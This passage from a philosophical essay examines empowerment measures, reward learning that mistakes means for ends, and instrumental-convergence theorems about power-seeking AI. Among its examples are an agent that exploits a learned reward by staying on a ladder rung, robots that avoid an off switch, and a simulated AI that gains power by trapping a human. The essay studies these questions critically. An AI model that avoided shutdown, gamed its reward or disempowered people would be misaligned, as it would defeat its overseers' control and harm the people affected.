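To tell Iris and Joan apart, we need to know something about their beliefs. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare lists of hospitals that a patient could choose from. For each of 15 comparisons, participants said which list gave more freedom of choice, which contained the best hospital, and which was better overall. The researchers concluded that a participant valued freedom intrinsically if they said that one list gave more freedom and was better overall, but also said that the other list's best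 hospital was at least as good.

More than 80 per cent of participants gave such an answer at least once, and participants gave one in 48 per cent of the cases where it was possible. Large majorities also judged *freedom* as if they were only counting hospitals. When participants judged which list was better overall, more of them followed rules that depended on how good the hospitals were.

This is better evidence than a bare preference for larger sets, because participants also said which hospital was best. Its strength still depends on how certain they were. Someone may name one hospital as the best but suspect that another would suit some patients better, which would make a longer list useful. Ferreira and colleagues report that preferences for flexibility do not explain their results. However, the participants were judging lists for other people. In an earlier laboratory experiment by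 Fabrice Le Lec and Benoît Tarroux, people choosing for themselves valued a set of options less than their favourite option in it. Perhaps they feared making a mistake when choosing from a larger set.

### Empowerment and the description of the world

At first sight, empowerment does not rank outcomes. If the effects of every action are certain, empowerment is a form of counting. It rises with the number of states the agent can reach, and that number depends on which states somebody has decided to distinguish. With certain effects, an agent that maximises empowerment also ranks its possible positions exactly as it would if it were equally likely to want any one of the states it could reach.

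On the empty grid that Klyubin and colleagues studied, the agent had 5.93 bits of empowerment over five steps, with a sensor that reported only its position. Suppose we replace that sensor with one that lists the agent's last five actions. The agent has five possible actions at each step, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible lists. Empowerment nearly doubles, to 11.61 bits, even though the agent can do exactly what it could do before.

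*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* gives a similar example. An agent in a world made of text could find a command that echoes whatever it types. By using the command, it could have an enormous variety of effects on what it reads, and so score close to the maximum. The agent in front of a mirror scores highly for the same reason. Measuring effects on the state of the world deals with both cases.

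But somebody then has to decide what counts as a different state of the world. If every physical detail counts, an agent could have a huge number of options just by waving its arms, because each gesture leaves the air in a different arrangement. If only some details count, whoever picks them has to judge which differences matter, as with the colours of the buses. Klyubin and colleagues have a principled answer, which is to count only the differences that the agent's own sensors can detect. But engineers choose a robot's sensors with some task in mind, and animals have senses that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. A view about which outcomes matter can therefore affect the measurement before anyone applies the formula.

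Someone also has to choose how many steps ahead to look. Imagine a robot at a crossing with a small cupboard on each of its four sides. In one step it can reach five cells, counting its own, so it has 2.32 bits of empowerment. A second robot, in a narrow corridor, can move only forwards or backwards, so it can reach three cells and has 1.58 bits. The first robot has more options over one step. But if the corridor leads to a large hall, the second robot may be able to reach 64 cells in ten steps, which gives it 6 bits, while the first can still reach only five cells.

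A poor choice of horizon can change what a machine does. Cannell describes an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an artificial assistant tried to keep another agent's options open in a small grid world. When the assistant looked far enough ahead, it moved aside and let the other agent go down a tunnel to a large reward. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the agent's path, because the tunnel offered few options in the near future. The right horizon depends on when the things worth reaching become available, so it can't be determined from facts about options alone.

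### Learning people's goals from their choices

If choices cannot show whether a person values something for its own sake, a machine that learns from choices can make the same mistake as an observer of Iris and Joan. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. The assistant should cook more vegetables if she likes them better, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

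Engineers often train AI systems by showing people pairs of short sequences of behaviour and asking which they prefer. The system then fits a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation, to the answers. The usual method assumes that people prefer the sequence that contains more reward, but people also think about what the sequence will lead to. Marklund and colleagues considered people who judge each sequence by the reward it contains plus the reward they expect afterwards, given the best possible behaviour. They proved that if the sequences are single steps from the same starting point, and there are enough comparisons to link all the situations, the system learns how promising each situation is instead of how good it is in itself.

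They then showed how badly this can turn out with a three-state example. The agent starts in a waiting state, where it gets a reward of 0 per step. It can try to move to a middle state, for a reward of −1, and from there to a goal state, for a large reward. It can stay in the middle state indefinitely, but after reaching the goal it has to return to the waiting state.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the agent has to wait 98 steps on average before it can move on. A full round then takes 100 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.99 per step, which is the best the agent can do. Suppose the system then wrongly learns that the middle state is worth 5, because people like to see the agent get there. Under the learned rewards, a full round earns 105 in 100 steps, or 1.05 per step, while staying in the middle state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and loses 1 per step under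 the true rewards, which is the worst possible result.

The mistake in this example is small because the middle state gets only a twentieth of the reward for the goal. If the system learned purely from people's judgements about single steps, it would make a much larger mistake. It would rate the middle state at about 97 and the goal at about 99, relative to the waiting state, because someone in the middle state is one step from the goal.

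Marklund and colleagues find the same pattern in an older experiment by Borja Ibarz and others, who trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung instead of finishing the level.

The danger is greatest when a good outcome can happen only rarely, while an agent can stay in a useful but unrewarding position for as long as it likes. Many options are like this. People can keep savings for decades but spend them only once, and a traveller can keep an open ticket until she uses it. A system that learned from people's efforts to save might learn to accumulate money and never spend any. This is a conjecture, since the theorem about slight mistakes covers only the three-state example, and its definition of the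 mistake is probably too strict for most real cases.

Some ways of confusing means with ends are harmless in theory. Marklund and colleagues discuss work by Bradley Knox and others on rewarding each action according to how it compares with the best action available. An agent rewarded this way would not stay in the middle state, because moving on to the goal is better, and its best plan is the one people wanted. But when Knox's group trained agents on rewards that only approximated this comparison, the agents did poorly.

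## The indexing objection

Even if a defender of options can show that having them is good in itself and can measure how many an agent has, she still has to say whose options count. Mijic and Cannell both appeal to instrumental convergence to support valuing power. The indexing objection is that convergence gives each agent a reason to want its own power, but no reason to want anyone else's.

### From each agent's power to everyone's

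Let Gᵢ stand for the goals of an agent *i* and Pᵢ for that agent's power, and let Rᵢ(x) mean that *i* has a reason to promote *x*. The argument from convergence is:

1. For nearly every agent *i*, Pᵢ helps to achieve Gᵢ.
2. Every agent has a reason to promote whatever helps to achieve its own goals.
3. Therefore, for nearly every agent *i*, Rᵢ(Pᵢ).

This is valid. But anyone who wants agents to keep options open for everybody needs a different conclusion:

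4. For nearly every agent *i* and every agent *j*, Rᵢ(Pⱼ).

Step 3 uses the same letter twice, so each agent has an agent-relative reason to promote its own power. Step 4 uses two different letters, which adds that agents have reason to promote one another's power. With ten agents, step 3 provides at most 10 reasons, while step 4 requires about 100. If Ann's goals do not include Ben and he is not useful to her, both premises can be true while step 4 is false.

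The mistake is easier to see with tooth-brushing. Nearly everyone has a reason to brush their own teeth, but it doesn't follow that everyone has a reason to brush everyone's teeth, or to increase the total amount of tooth-brushing in the world. The mistake is harder to see with power because "power is useful to everyone" doesn't specify whose power is meant. The phrase can mean that each person's power is useful to that person, which is plausible, or that power is useful to everyone no matter who has it, which is false of a burglar's power to open locks.

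Critics accuse John Stuart Mill of a similar mistake. In *Utilitarianism* he argued that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is therefore a good to all people taken together. But even if Ann's happiness is good for Ann and Ben's is good for Ben, Ann may still have no reason to make Ben happy. Mill later explained in a letter that he had meant only that if each person's happiness is a good, the sum must be a good too. This inference is much better, but it assumes that Ann's happiness is good, and not merely good for her. An argument for everyone's options would need a similar premise. The usefulness of Ann's options can't provide it, because it shows only that they are good for Ann.

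Even if the objection succeeds, agents may have reasons to protect each other's power. A mother's goals may include her children's freedom, and a merchant may profit from customers who can afford to buy. Alan Gewirth and Korsgaard have argued that people who claim freedom for themselves are committed to respecting it in others. But each of these reasons depends on something besides convergence, such as the mother's love or the merchant's need for customers.

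### Agents "considered in isolation"

A commenter called Carl raised this problem with Mijic in 2008. Mijic had suggested that a very large collection of agents might end up agreeing about the right thing to do. Carl imagined an agent X that wants as much suffering and as little pleasure as possible, and an agent Y that wants the reverse. Both see that certain capabilities are useful for almost any goal, but each wants agents that share its own values to have them. Each would prefer agents as a whole to be less capable if this served its own aims better.

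Mijic replies that he meant each agent "considered in isolation". This makes his claim consistent, but X and Y now agree only in the way that two people who both want the last seat on a train agree. An agent considered in isolation also has nobody else to deal with, so a rule worked out for it gives no guidance about how to treat others.

Nearly all agents might pursue their own power as a means, but many, including X and Y, would not pursue everyone's power. "Promote everyone's power" therefore fails Mijic's own test for a final value. "Promote your own power" may pass it, but if X and Y both adopt this as a final value, they will still be rivals, only now they will want power for its own sake.

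Carl's example also shows that the index need not be the agent itself. X wants capabilities for any agent that shares its values, and would not want them for its own future self if it expected to change sides. Bostrom similarly notes that software that can copy itself or move between machines may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, but has a strong reason to ensure that something keeps pursuing its goals. So convergence gives an agent a reason to promote the power of whoever will pursue its goals. This is usually the agent itself and sometimes its allies, but it excludes everyone whose power does not advance those goals.

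### Hobbes on power

Three and a half centuries earlier, in chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined a man's power as his present means to obtain "some future apparent good". The good is "apparent" because it is whatever the man takes to be good, so his definition is close to the first premise of the argument from convergence. In the next chapter, Hobbes wrote that all mankind has a restless desire for "power after power" that ends only in death. He thought this was not always greed, because people cannot be sure of keeping the means to live well that they already have unless they acquire more.

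Hobbes had given a different account in *The Elements of Law*, which he circulated in 1640. He wrote that because one man's power hinders the effects of another's, power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another". On this account, if Ann's power exceeds Ben's by 3, his falls short of hers by 3. Nobody could increase the power of both relative to each other, so nobody could follow the instruction "promote everyone's power".

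Some abilities fit the definition in *Leviathan* better. If Ann and Ben both learn to read, each is better able to get what they want. Armies are more like the power in *The Elements of Law*, since a larger army is of little use to a king whose neighbour has enlarged his by as much. But both accounts make power a means to the goals of the person who has it.

### The argument for convergence

In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "basic drives" and said they would be present unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading, because it suggests an urge that the system feels and may struggle to resist. Most people fill out a tax return to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, and we wouldn't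 say they have a drive to do it. An artificial agent might seek power for the same kind of reason.

Bostrom states the thesis in terms of means that make "the agent's goal" more likely to be realised, so his wording already indexes it to an agent. He says more about this when he discusses technology. Mechanised looms made cloth cheaper to produce but threatened to make handloom weavers' skills obsolete, and the weavers may have had good reasons to oppose the looms. He concludes that we can judge the drawbacks and benefits of a technology only by the final values of some specified agents.

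Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed the idea mathematically. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states. In each state it picks an action, which determines how likely each state is to come next. A reward function R represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. The discount rate γ works like β in Cannell's argument, so it is close to 1 for a far-sighted agent. V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in state *s* and makes the best possible choices. Its power in that state, which they write in capitals, is

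$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

where E means the average over the different goals the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front converts a total into a kind of average per step, which stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Imagine a robot at a fork in a corridor. One way leads to a switch that turns it off for good. The other leads to two connected rooms, and the robot can stay in either or move between them. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Once the robot is off, it gets the reward for that state forever, which is 1/2 on average, so its POWER is 1/2. If it is in one of the rooms, it can settle in whichever has the higher reward. The higher of two such numbers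 is 2/3 on average, so its POWER is 2/3. With *n* rooms, all connected to one another, its POWER would be *n*/(*n* + 1).

For their main theorems, Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards, which need not be random, and consider all the ways of rearranging them among the states. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them to the off state and the two rooms. The off state gets the 3 in two of these, and a robot that cares mainly about the long run will then switch itself off. In the other four, it will go to the rooms. Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an action that keeps more options open is best in at least as many rearrangements as one that keeps fewer open.

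Only one agent appears in these calculations. V* depends on what the robot can do, and the average is over goals the robot might have. Any people in the building matter only because they affect which state comes next, as a sticky door would. We could calculate a person's POWER in the same way, from her actions and possible goals, but the theorems about the robot would give it no reason to increase her POWER. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

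### Two agents and ten units

Suppose Ann wants to build a telescope and Ben wants to restore a church, and neither cares about the other's project. They have ten units of building materials between them, and each unit raises its holder's chance of success by 0.1. If they divide the materials equally, each has a 0.5 chance of success. Each would do best with all ten units, which would guarantee their own success and the other's failure. Their goals conflict only over the materials, since the world has room for both a telescope and a church.

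Convergence correctly implies that each of them has a reason to want more, but it gives neither a reason to leave five units for the other. Even someone who cared about the sum of their chances would have no reason to prefer an equal division, because that sum is always 1.

Ann's attitude to materials she can't have depends on what determines her success. The table compares a case in which only her own units matter with one in which she competes with Ben and her chance of success is her share of all the units they still hold. The last column gives her power as Hobbes defined it in *The Elements of Law*.

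| Units held | Ann's chance if only her own units matter | Ann's chance if they compete | Ann's excess over Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann 5, Ben 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ann 6, Ben 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Ann 5, Ben 4, after a fire destroys one of his | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Ann 5, Ben 0, after a fire destroys all of his | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

If only her own units matter, Ann has no reason to set fire to Ben's materials, but she also has no reason to cross the yard and put out a fire there. If she and Ben are competing, she has a reason to start one.

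Ten units could also be more than they need. If three are enough for the telescope and four for the church, both can be certain of success with three units to spare. However, Bostrom doubts that an agent with a modest goal will stop when it has enough. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it has counted correctly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but is still worth doing if the agent gives up nothing it cares about. Similarly, Ann might want a fourth unit for a spare mirror and a fifth for a fence. Ben's loss would not matter to her unless she cared about him or needed him for something.

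Bostrom adds the qualification that agents unsure whether they have rivals of similar strength must think strategically, and he says that we don't fully understand how this affects their reasons to seek resources. An agent that arrives late may find that others have claimed everything, and then trying to expand would be pointless.

### Experiments with two agents

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, used simulations to test whether two agents' power conflicts when their goals are unrelated. One agent represented a human and the other a powerful AI. For each of many pairs of random reward functions, the human first learned the best way to act while the AI moved at random. The researchers then kept the human's behaviour fixed while the AI learned its best response, because they assumed a powerful AI would learn much faster than people. They calculated a version of POWER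 for each agent, based on how well it could expect to do from each pair of positions.

Across the 961 pairs of positions in a 31-cell maze, the human's and the AI's POWER were negatively correlated, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. The correlation was −0.54 for short-sighted agents that could pass through each other. When the human stayed in the same place, the human's POWER was 0.680 with the AI in a corridor and 0.653 with the AI at a junction, where the AI had more ways to go.

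The researchers then stopped the agents from sharing a cell, so that one could block the other. This reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, with a correlation of −0.45, because both did worse when they were next to each other and so shared an interest in keeping apart. It increased the conflict between far-sighted agents, whose correlation went from −0.32 to −0.45. The AI had the most POWER when it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage was visible only when the discount rate was above about 0.9.

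In an earlier experiment on a grid of nine cells, a human and an AI with the same goals had equal POWER in every position. The human had slightly more POWER with the AI in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because the AI was better at pursuing their shared goals. This is what we would expect if agents have reason to promote the power of whoever will pursue their goals. The researchers also gave the agents identical goals some of the time and unrelated goals the rest. The correlation between the agents' POWER was negative until their goals were identical about a fifth of the time.

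These experiments support the idea that unrelated goals can lead to conflict over power, but their design causes some of the conflict. The human can't adapt to what the AI does. The rewards also depend on where both agents are, so each agent in effect cares about the other's position, whereas Ann did not care about Ben's church. An AI that can move freely can bring about the pairs of positions it likes, and these are often bad for the human. When the agents couldn't block each other, the AI's own POWER hardly depended on where the human was, so it had little to gain from weakening the human. Harris and simonsdsuo say their conclusions are based on examples rather than a systematic investigation.

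### If convergence is weaker than claimed

Several philosophers think that fewer agents have reason to seek power than Bostrom and Omohundro suggest. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way.

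Gallow then imagines an intelligent agent with randomly selected desires and asks which choices it is more likely to make than we would expect by chance. Gallow finds that the agent favours choices that leave less to luck, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later, but finds no similar tendency to favour survival or acquiring resources. The later choices are the agent's own, so the index is the same as before, even though a defender of options might welcome the result about them.

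Gallow also remarks that if "power" just means the ability to achieve one's ends, whatever they are, we have no reason to assume that an AI can gain power only if humanity loses it. This is right, as Ann and Ben's case shows when there are three units to spare. But the indexing objection does not depend on one agent's gain being another's loss. Even if Ann would lose nothing by leaving Ben's materials alone, convergence gives her no reason to protect them.

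Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. To show that AI agents would permanently disempower humanity, we would have to show that they want power enough to gain it in this way, which depends on what else they care about.

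He also criticises the theorems. Suppose we replace the robot's off switch with Dreamland, a set of ten connected states that the robot can never leave and in which it harmlessly counts sheep. By the earlier formula its POWER there is 10/11, compared with 2/3 in the two rooms. If we rearrange twelve different rewards among the twelve states, the highest falls in Dreamland in ten out of every twelve arrangements. The theorems would then suggest that most robots will choose to count sheep forever. We might reply that a sensible robot would regard the ten states as much the same, like buses that differ only in colour. But then counting states does not reliably predict what robots will do, and the prediction that they will avoid the off switch also came from counting states.

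Thorstad's other main criticism is that the rearrangements do not show which preferences an agent could easily have had. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the two numbers that represent these preferences does not mean he could easily have grown up with the opposite ones. We can therefore learn little about the agents people will actually build from the number of goals that favour power, unless we also know how training affects agents' goals. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful kinds of power-seeking.

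There are further doubts about the premise. Nathaniel Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the leading philosophical accounts of promotion do not support the argument's alarming conclusions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he thinks the claim may be of limited use for predicting what agents will do, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give it.

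If these critics are right, Ann may have less reason to take Ben's materials, but she still has no reason to protect them. In the notation above, the critics cast doubt on many claims of the form Rᵢ(Pᵢ) but add none of the form Rᵢ(Pⱼ). Their criticisms also weaken Mijic's and Cannell's arguments, which both base the case for power on its usefulness for nearly any goal. If many agents would be better off fetching the milk than seeking power, the case that every kind of mind has reason to accept power as a value is much weaker.

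Thorstad notes that seeking power in Turner's sense is compatible with a selfless wish to benefit humanity. An agent with this wish would have reason both to gain power and to protect people. But an agent that wanted only to save the whales could have just as much reason to gain power, and it would protect people only if that was good for whales.

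## Practical reasons for an agent to keep others' options open

Ann had no reason to protect Ben's materials unless she cared about him or needed him for something. But if agents need one another often enough, an agent that wants options only for itself might have good reason to protect others' options.

Suppose Ben has a furnace for making church windows, and sells Ann glass for her telescope. With his glass, the telescope is worth 8 to her after she has paid him. With the best glass she can make herself, it is worth 2. His furnace burns wood that she could take, and the wood is worth 4 to her. Leaving it to him brings her 8 − 2 = 6 and costs her 4, so she leaves it. In general, an agent that cares only about its own goals has reason to preserve another agent's option as long as

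$$B > C$$

where B is the benefit it expects from the other's having the option, and C is what it gives up in options of its own. Its own goals determine the size of both.

Now suppose Ann gets better at making glass and can build a telescope worth 5 without Ben. The benefit of his furnace falls to 8 − 5 = 3, which is less than 4, so she takes the wood, even though Ben's glass is as good as before. He could lower his price until the benefit is above 4 again, but only if he can live on what she pays.

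Even while Ann needs Ben, she has reason to preserve only some of his options. She needs his skill and his furnace, and it makes no difference to her whether he is free to restore the church or leave town. If she could easily force him to work, she would have reason to preserve his ability to make glass and remove his ability to refuse. Slaveholders had reasons of this kind to keep slaves alive and fit for work.

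### Trading and taking

In 1817, David Ricardo popularized the argument that people can gain from trade even with someone who is worse at everything. Suppose that in an hour Ann can make 6 panes of glass or 6 hinges, while Ben can make 1 pane or 2 hinges. If Ann makes 3 panes and swaps them for 4 of Ben's hinges, she gets 4 hinges in the time she would have taken to make 3. Ben gets 3 panes for two hours of work, when making them himself would have taken three.

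Ricardo's argument does not guarantee that Ann will always have a use for Ben. He compared trading with not trading, but Ann can also take what Ben has. Suppose an hour's work burns one load of wood, whoever does it, and that Ann has time to spare but not enough wood. Ben burns two loads to make his 4 hinges. Ann could make 12 with the same wood, so she would gain 12 hinges by robbing him, compared with 1 by trading with him.

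Ann might hold back from cheating Ben because she expects to deal with him again. Suppose that each year they both gain 3 if they keep an agreement and 1 if neither does. If only one of them keeps it, the one who cheats gains 4 and the other gains 0. Once Ann cheats, Ben will never trust her again, and they will each gain 1 in any later year. If there is always a 1/2 chance of another year, Ann can expect 6 in total by keeping the agreement and 5 by cheating. If the chance is only 1/4, she can expect 4 by keeping it and about 4.3 by cheating. She does at least as well by keeping the agreement only if the chance is at least 1/3, so she loses this reason when she expects their dealings to end soon.

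### Gauthier on agreement

In *Morals by agreement*, David Gauthier (1986) tried to find a reason for honesty that does not depend on future dealings. He wanted to show that agents have reason to accept moral limits even if they take no interest in one another. He argued that they should become "constrained maximisers", who keep agreements with others disposed to do the same, even when they could gain by cheating. Other people can then trust them, so they get the benefits of cooperation that a known cheat misses.

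This depends on how well people can read each other. Take the payoffs from the last example, but suppose that Ann and Ben will meet only once. Ben is a constrained maximiser, and he judges Ann's character correctly with probability *p*. If he thinks she will cheat, he protects himself and they both get 1. As an honest person, Ann can expect

$$3p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 2p$$

and as a cheat she can expect

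$$1p + 4(1-p) = 4 - 3p$$

Honesty is better for her if *p* is above 3/5. If Ben is right nine times out of ten, she can expect 2.8 as an honest person and 1.3 as a cheat. If he can only guess, she can expect 2 as an honest person and 2.5 as a cheat.

Koons (1994) identifies two conditions in Gauthier's argument. The first is that universal injustice must leave everybody worse off than universal justice would, which is not true of an agent strong enough to do well in a free-for-all. The second is that people must have a reasonably good chance of recognising what kind of decision-maker they are dealing with, which they lack if nobody can read the agent's intentions.

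Many philosophers also doubt that a good reason to acquire a disposition is a good reason to act on it. Ann might benefit from being the sort of person who would burn down her own workshop if anyone robbed it, since thieves would stay away. It doesn't follow that she should burn it down after a robbery. Gauthier needs a further argument that keeping a promise against one's own interests is different.

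He also had to say what the agents would agree to. Suppose Ann and Ben can each produce 4 alone, or 12 between them if they cooperate, so that cooperation adds 4. Each would like to have all of this gain, and a party's relative concession is the fraction of it that the party gives up. Gauthier's rule was to make the largest relative concession as small as possible. If Ann took 3 of the additional 4, Ben would have to concede three quarters. If they divide it equally, each concedes half, and both end up with 6. (In 2013 Gauthier stopped treating the problem as a bargain and adopted a different rule, but it gives the same result here.)

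But if Ann can steal 3 from Ben before they negotiate, they start with 7 and 1, and the same rule leaves them with 9 and 3. Gauthier therefore added a "proviso", based on Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, which forbids people to better themselves by making others worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, people will comply with the agreement only if its starting point was free of coercion. Ben would have little reason to cooperate willingly on terms that reward the theft.

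The proviso still protects Ben less than a defender of everyone's options might want. Lehning (1990) notes in *Right Constraints?* that it forbids making another person worse off than they would have been in one's absence, but doesn't require making them better off. So Ann may not set fire to Ben's yard for her own gain, but she doesn't have to help put out a fire she didn't start.

It is also unclear why Ann should accept the proviso if she does not need Ben's cooperation, because Gauthier's argument is about people who have something to gain from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the objection that agents who reason this way would find it irrational to treat truly powerless people as equals, since doing so brings no mutual advantage.

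### Hume's weaker creatures

People who have nothing to offer may still be able to make trouble. Suppose Ann has reached the stage where Ben's furnace is worth only 3 to her. If she takes his wood, he will try to wreck her workshop, and he has a 1/2 chance of succeeding, in which case she loses 5. Leaving him alone saves her an expected 2.5, so the benefit of doing so rises from 3 to 5.5, which is again more than the 4 she would get from the wood.

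Deterrence protects Ben whether or not he is useful, but Ann would prefer that he couldn't deter her, because taking the wood would then leave her 4 − 3 = 1 better off. If she can lock up his tools for less than 1, she has reason to do this first and then take the wood. Deterrence therefore gives her a reason to remove the ability that protects him, unlike trade, which gives her a reason to preserve some of his abilities.

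In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume described what happens to those who cannot resist at all. He argued that rules of justice and property exist only because they are useful. If nature gave everyone more than they wanted, nobody would bother to divide things into mine and yours. After a shipwreck, nobody would blame a survivor for grabbing whatever would keep him afloat, whoever owned it.

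Hume then imagines a species of rational creatures living among us, too weak in body and mind ever to make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He thinks humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could have no property. He writes that "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". In *Hume on Resentment*, Annette Baier points out that these creatures can obey orders, give up possessions and resent their position. They have many of the abilities we associate with rights, but the conventions of justice neither include nor benefit them.

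Hume says this is plainly our situation with regard to animals. He adds that Europeans' superiority over the peoples they called "barbarous Indians" tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. Hume's use of "imagine" suggests he thought the Europeans were mistaken. An agent that acts on its own estimate of who can resist will sometimes be wrong, and the people it misjudges will suffer.

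The creatures in Hume's example have some protection, because he assumes that people feel some compassion. An agent that wants only its own options may have no compassion. Hume also considers beings that could each survive and reproduce without help, and concludes that they would be incapable of justice. This case is closer to that of an agent that no longer needs others. Hume thought that people extend justice further as their dealings with other societies grow, but by the same reasoning they could withdraw it if those dealings stopped being useful.

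Some defenders of mutual advantage have tried to include the weak:

- Lawrence Becker argues that most disabled people already contribute to society, or could with suitable help, and that people would agree to insure one another against needing care.
- Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers argue that people who depend on others contribute by building trust, which makes every agreement cheaper to enforce.
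- Andrew Cohen argues that stronger parties can protect the weak through their own agreements. For example, Bob might cooperate with Jane only if she recognises duties to his dog.

Insurance appeals to people who may one day need it, so an agent certain that it will never become weak has no reason to want it. A climate of trust is worth little to an agent that can easily enforce its demands. Cohen's proposal protects the dog even if it is no use to Jane, but only if Bob loves the dog and Jane needs Bob. Julia Tanner objected that the protection of animals would then depend on which animals people happen to care about.

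### The argument from novelty

Other agents may also be useful in ways nobody can predict. An agent that plans far ahead does not know which inventions, ideas or skills it will need, and independent agents look where it would not. If it destroys them or directs everything they do, it loses whatever they would have found. Some writers on AI hope that an advanced system would preserve human freedom for this reason, whatever its final goal.

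Suppose Ann needs a new kind of lens, and any one person has a 0.3 chance of discovering it. If Ann has an assistant who thinks exactly as she does, they will succeed or fail together, and the chance is still 0.3. If Ben searches independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1 - 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.51$$

Here Ann has a reason to let Ben follow his own ideas, because the more closely she directs him, the more he resembles the assistant. This improves on the furnace case, where she might do just as well by forcing him to work. She also has a reason to be careful with people who seem useless now, because she may be unable to replace them if she is wrong about them.

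But the benefit shrinks as the number of independent people grows. Adding Ben raises the chance of success by 0.21, while adding a tenth person raises it by only about 0.012. If Ann gives up the same amount for each person she leaves free, she will at some point do better not to leave any more people free. So an agent could want independent minds without wanting eight billion of them. It might also learn enough by keeping a small population, or by building new minds that think differently from its own and need fewer resources.

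People who make this argument can admit that the protection lasts only while humans open up more possibilities than they close off. Humans could lose it by becoming repetitive or by getting in the way of more inventive minds. An agent may also have reasons to dislike novelty. Ben might discover a weapon as well as a better lens, and an agent that already has most of what it needs could prefer predictable neighbours.

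An agent that is unsure what it will need has reason to keep many futures open *to itself*. Treating this as a reason to keep as many futures as possible open to the world would repeat the mistake about the index. A future in which Ben controls all the land is one of the world's possible futures, but it is not one of Ann's options, so her uncertainty gives her no reason to preserve it.

Defenders sometimes reply that a wise agent is uncertain about its goals too, and so should not close off futures it may later value. This uncertainty would make the agent more careful, but only about things it might come to value, and Ben's freedom might not be one of them. An agent could also want to keep its present goals. Bostrom and Gallow both argue that agents often have reason to prevent changes in what they want.

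### Leaving room for other aims

AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell give a different argument in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (January 2025). They start with someone whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, the baker does not care if the oven melts or the leftover eggs end up on the floor. Before he can bake it, though, he has to buy cocoa powder. Buying cocoa is only a means to the cake, so he will avoid breaking the eggs or ruining the oven in the process, because he still needs them.

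Their next example is a chef whose only final goal is the long-term success of a restaurant. When a customer orders a chocolate cake, baking it becomes an instrumental goal. The chef does not know what tomorrow's customers will order, so he looks after tools and ingredients that might be useful for any dish. He also tries not to get in the way of the other chefs cooking in the same kitchen.

In both cases, pursuing something as a means involves leaving room for other aims. Instrumental goals thus seem less dangerous than the theorems about power suggest, since an agent that wants resources as a means will not wreck everything else to get them. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest exploring whether an AI could have only instrumental goals and no final goal.

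However, the chefs cooperate because they share a final goal. The chef keeps the pastry oven working because his colleagues' dishes help the restaurant. He has no such reason to look after a rival restaurant's oven, and he may be pleased if it breaks. He also has no reason to protect his colleagues' freedom to leave and work for the rival. If his own restaurant stops serving desserts, he will have no further use for the pastry oven. Carl's agents X and Y behaved the same way, since each wanted capabilities for whoever shared its aims.

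An agent with no final goal would not have this bias towards its own side. But it would still need to know which other aims to leave room for, because some are incompatible. For example, one person may want a field for a school while another wants it for a car park. If the agent's designers tell it to leave room for the aims that humans might have, it may well protect human options. Instrumental reasoning alone would not have produced that protection, which depends on the designers' choice of whose aims count.

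### Guarantees made in advance

Ben can see that Ann is getting better at making glass, and he might ask for a guarantee while she still needs him. At present his furnace brings her 6 a year and costs her 4, a gain of 2. Once she can manage without him, leaving him the wood will bring her 3 and cost her 4, a loss of 1. If he refuses to sell her any glass without a promise of protection, she can promise up to two later years of protection for each year she needs him and still not lose overall.

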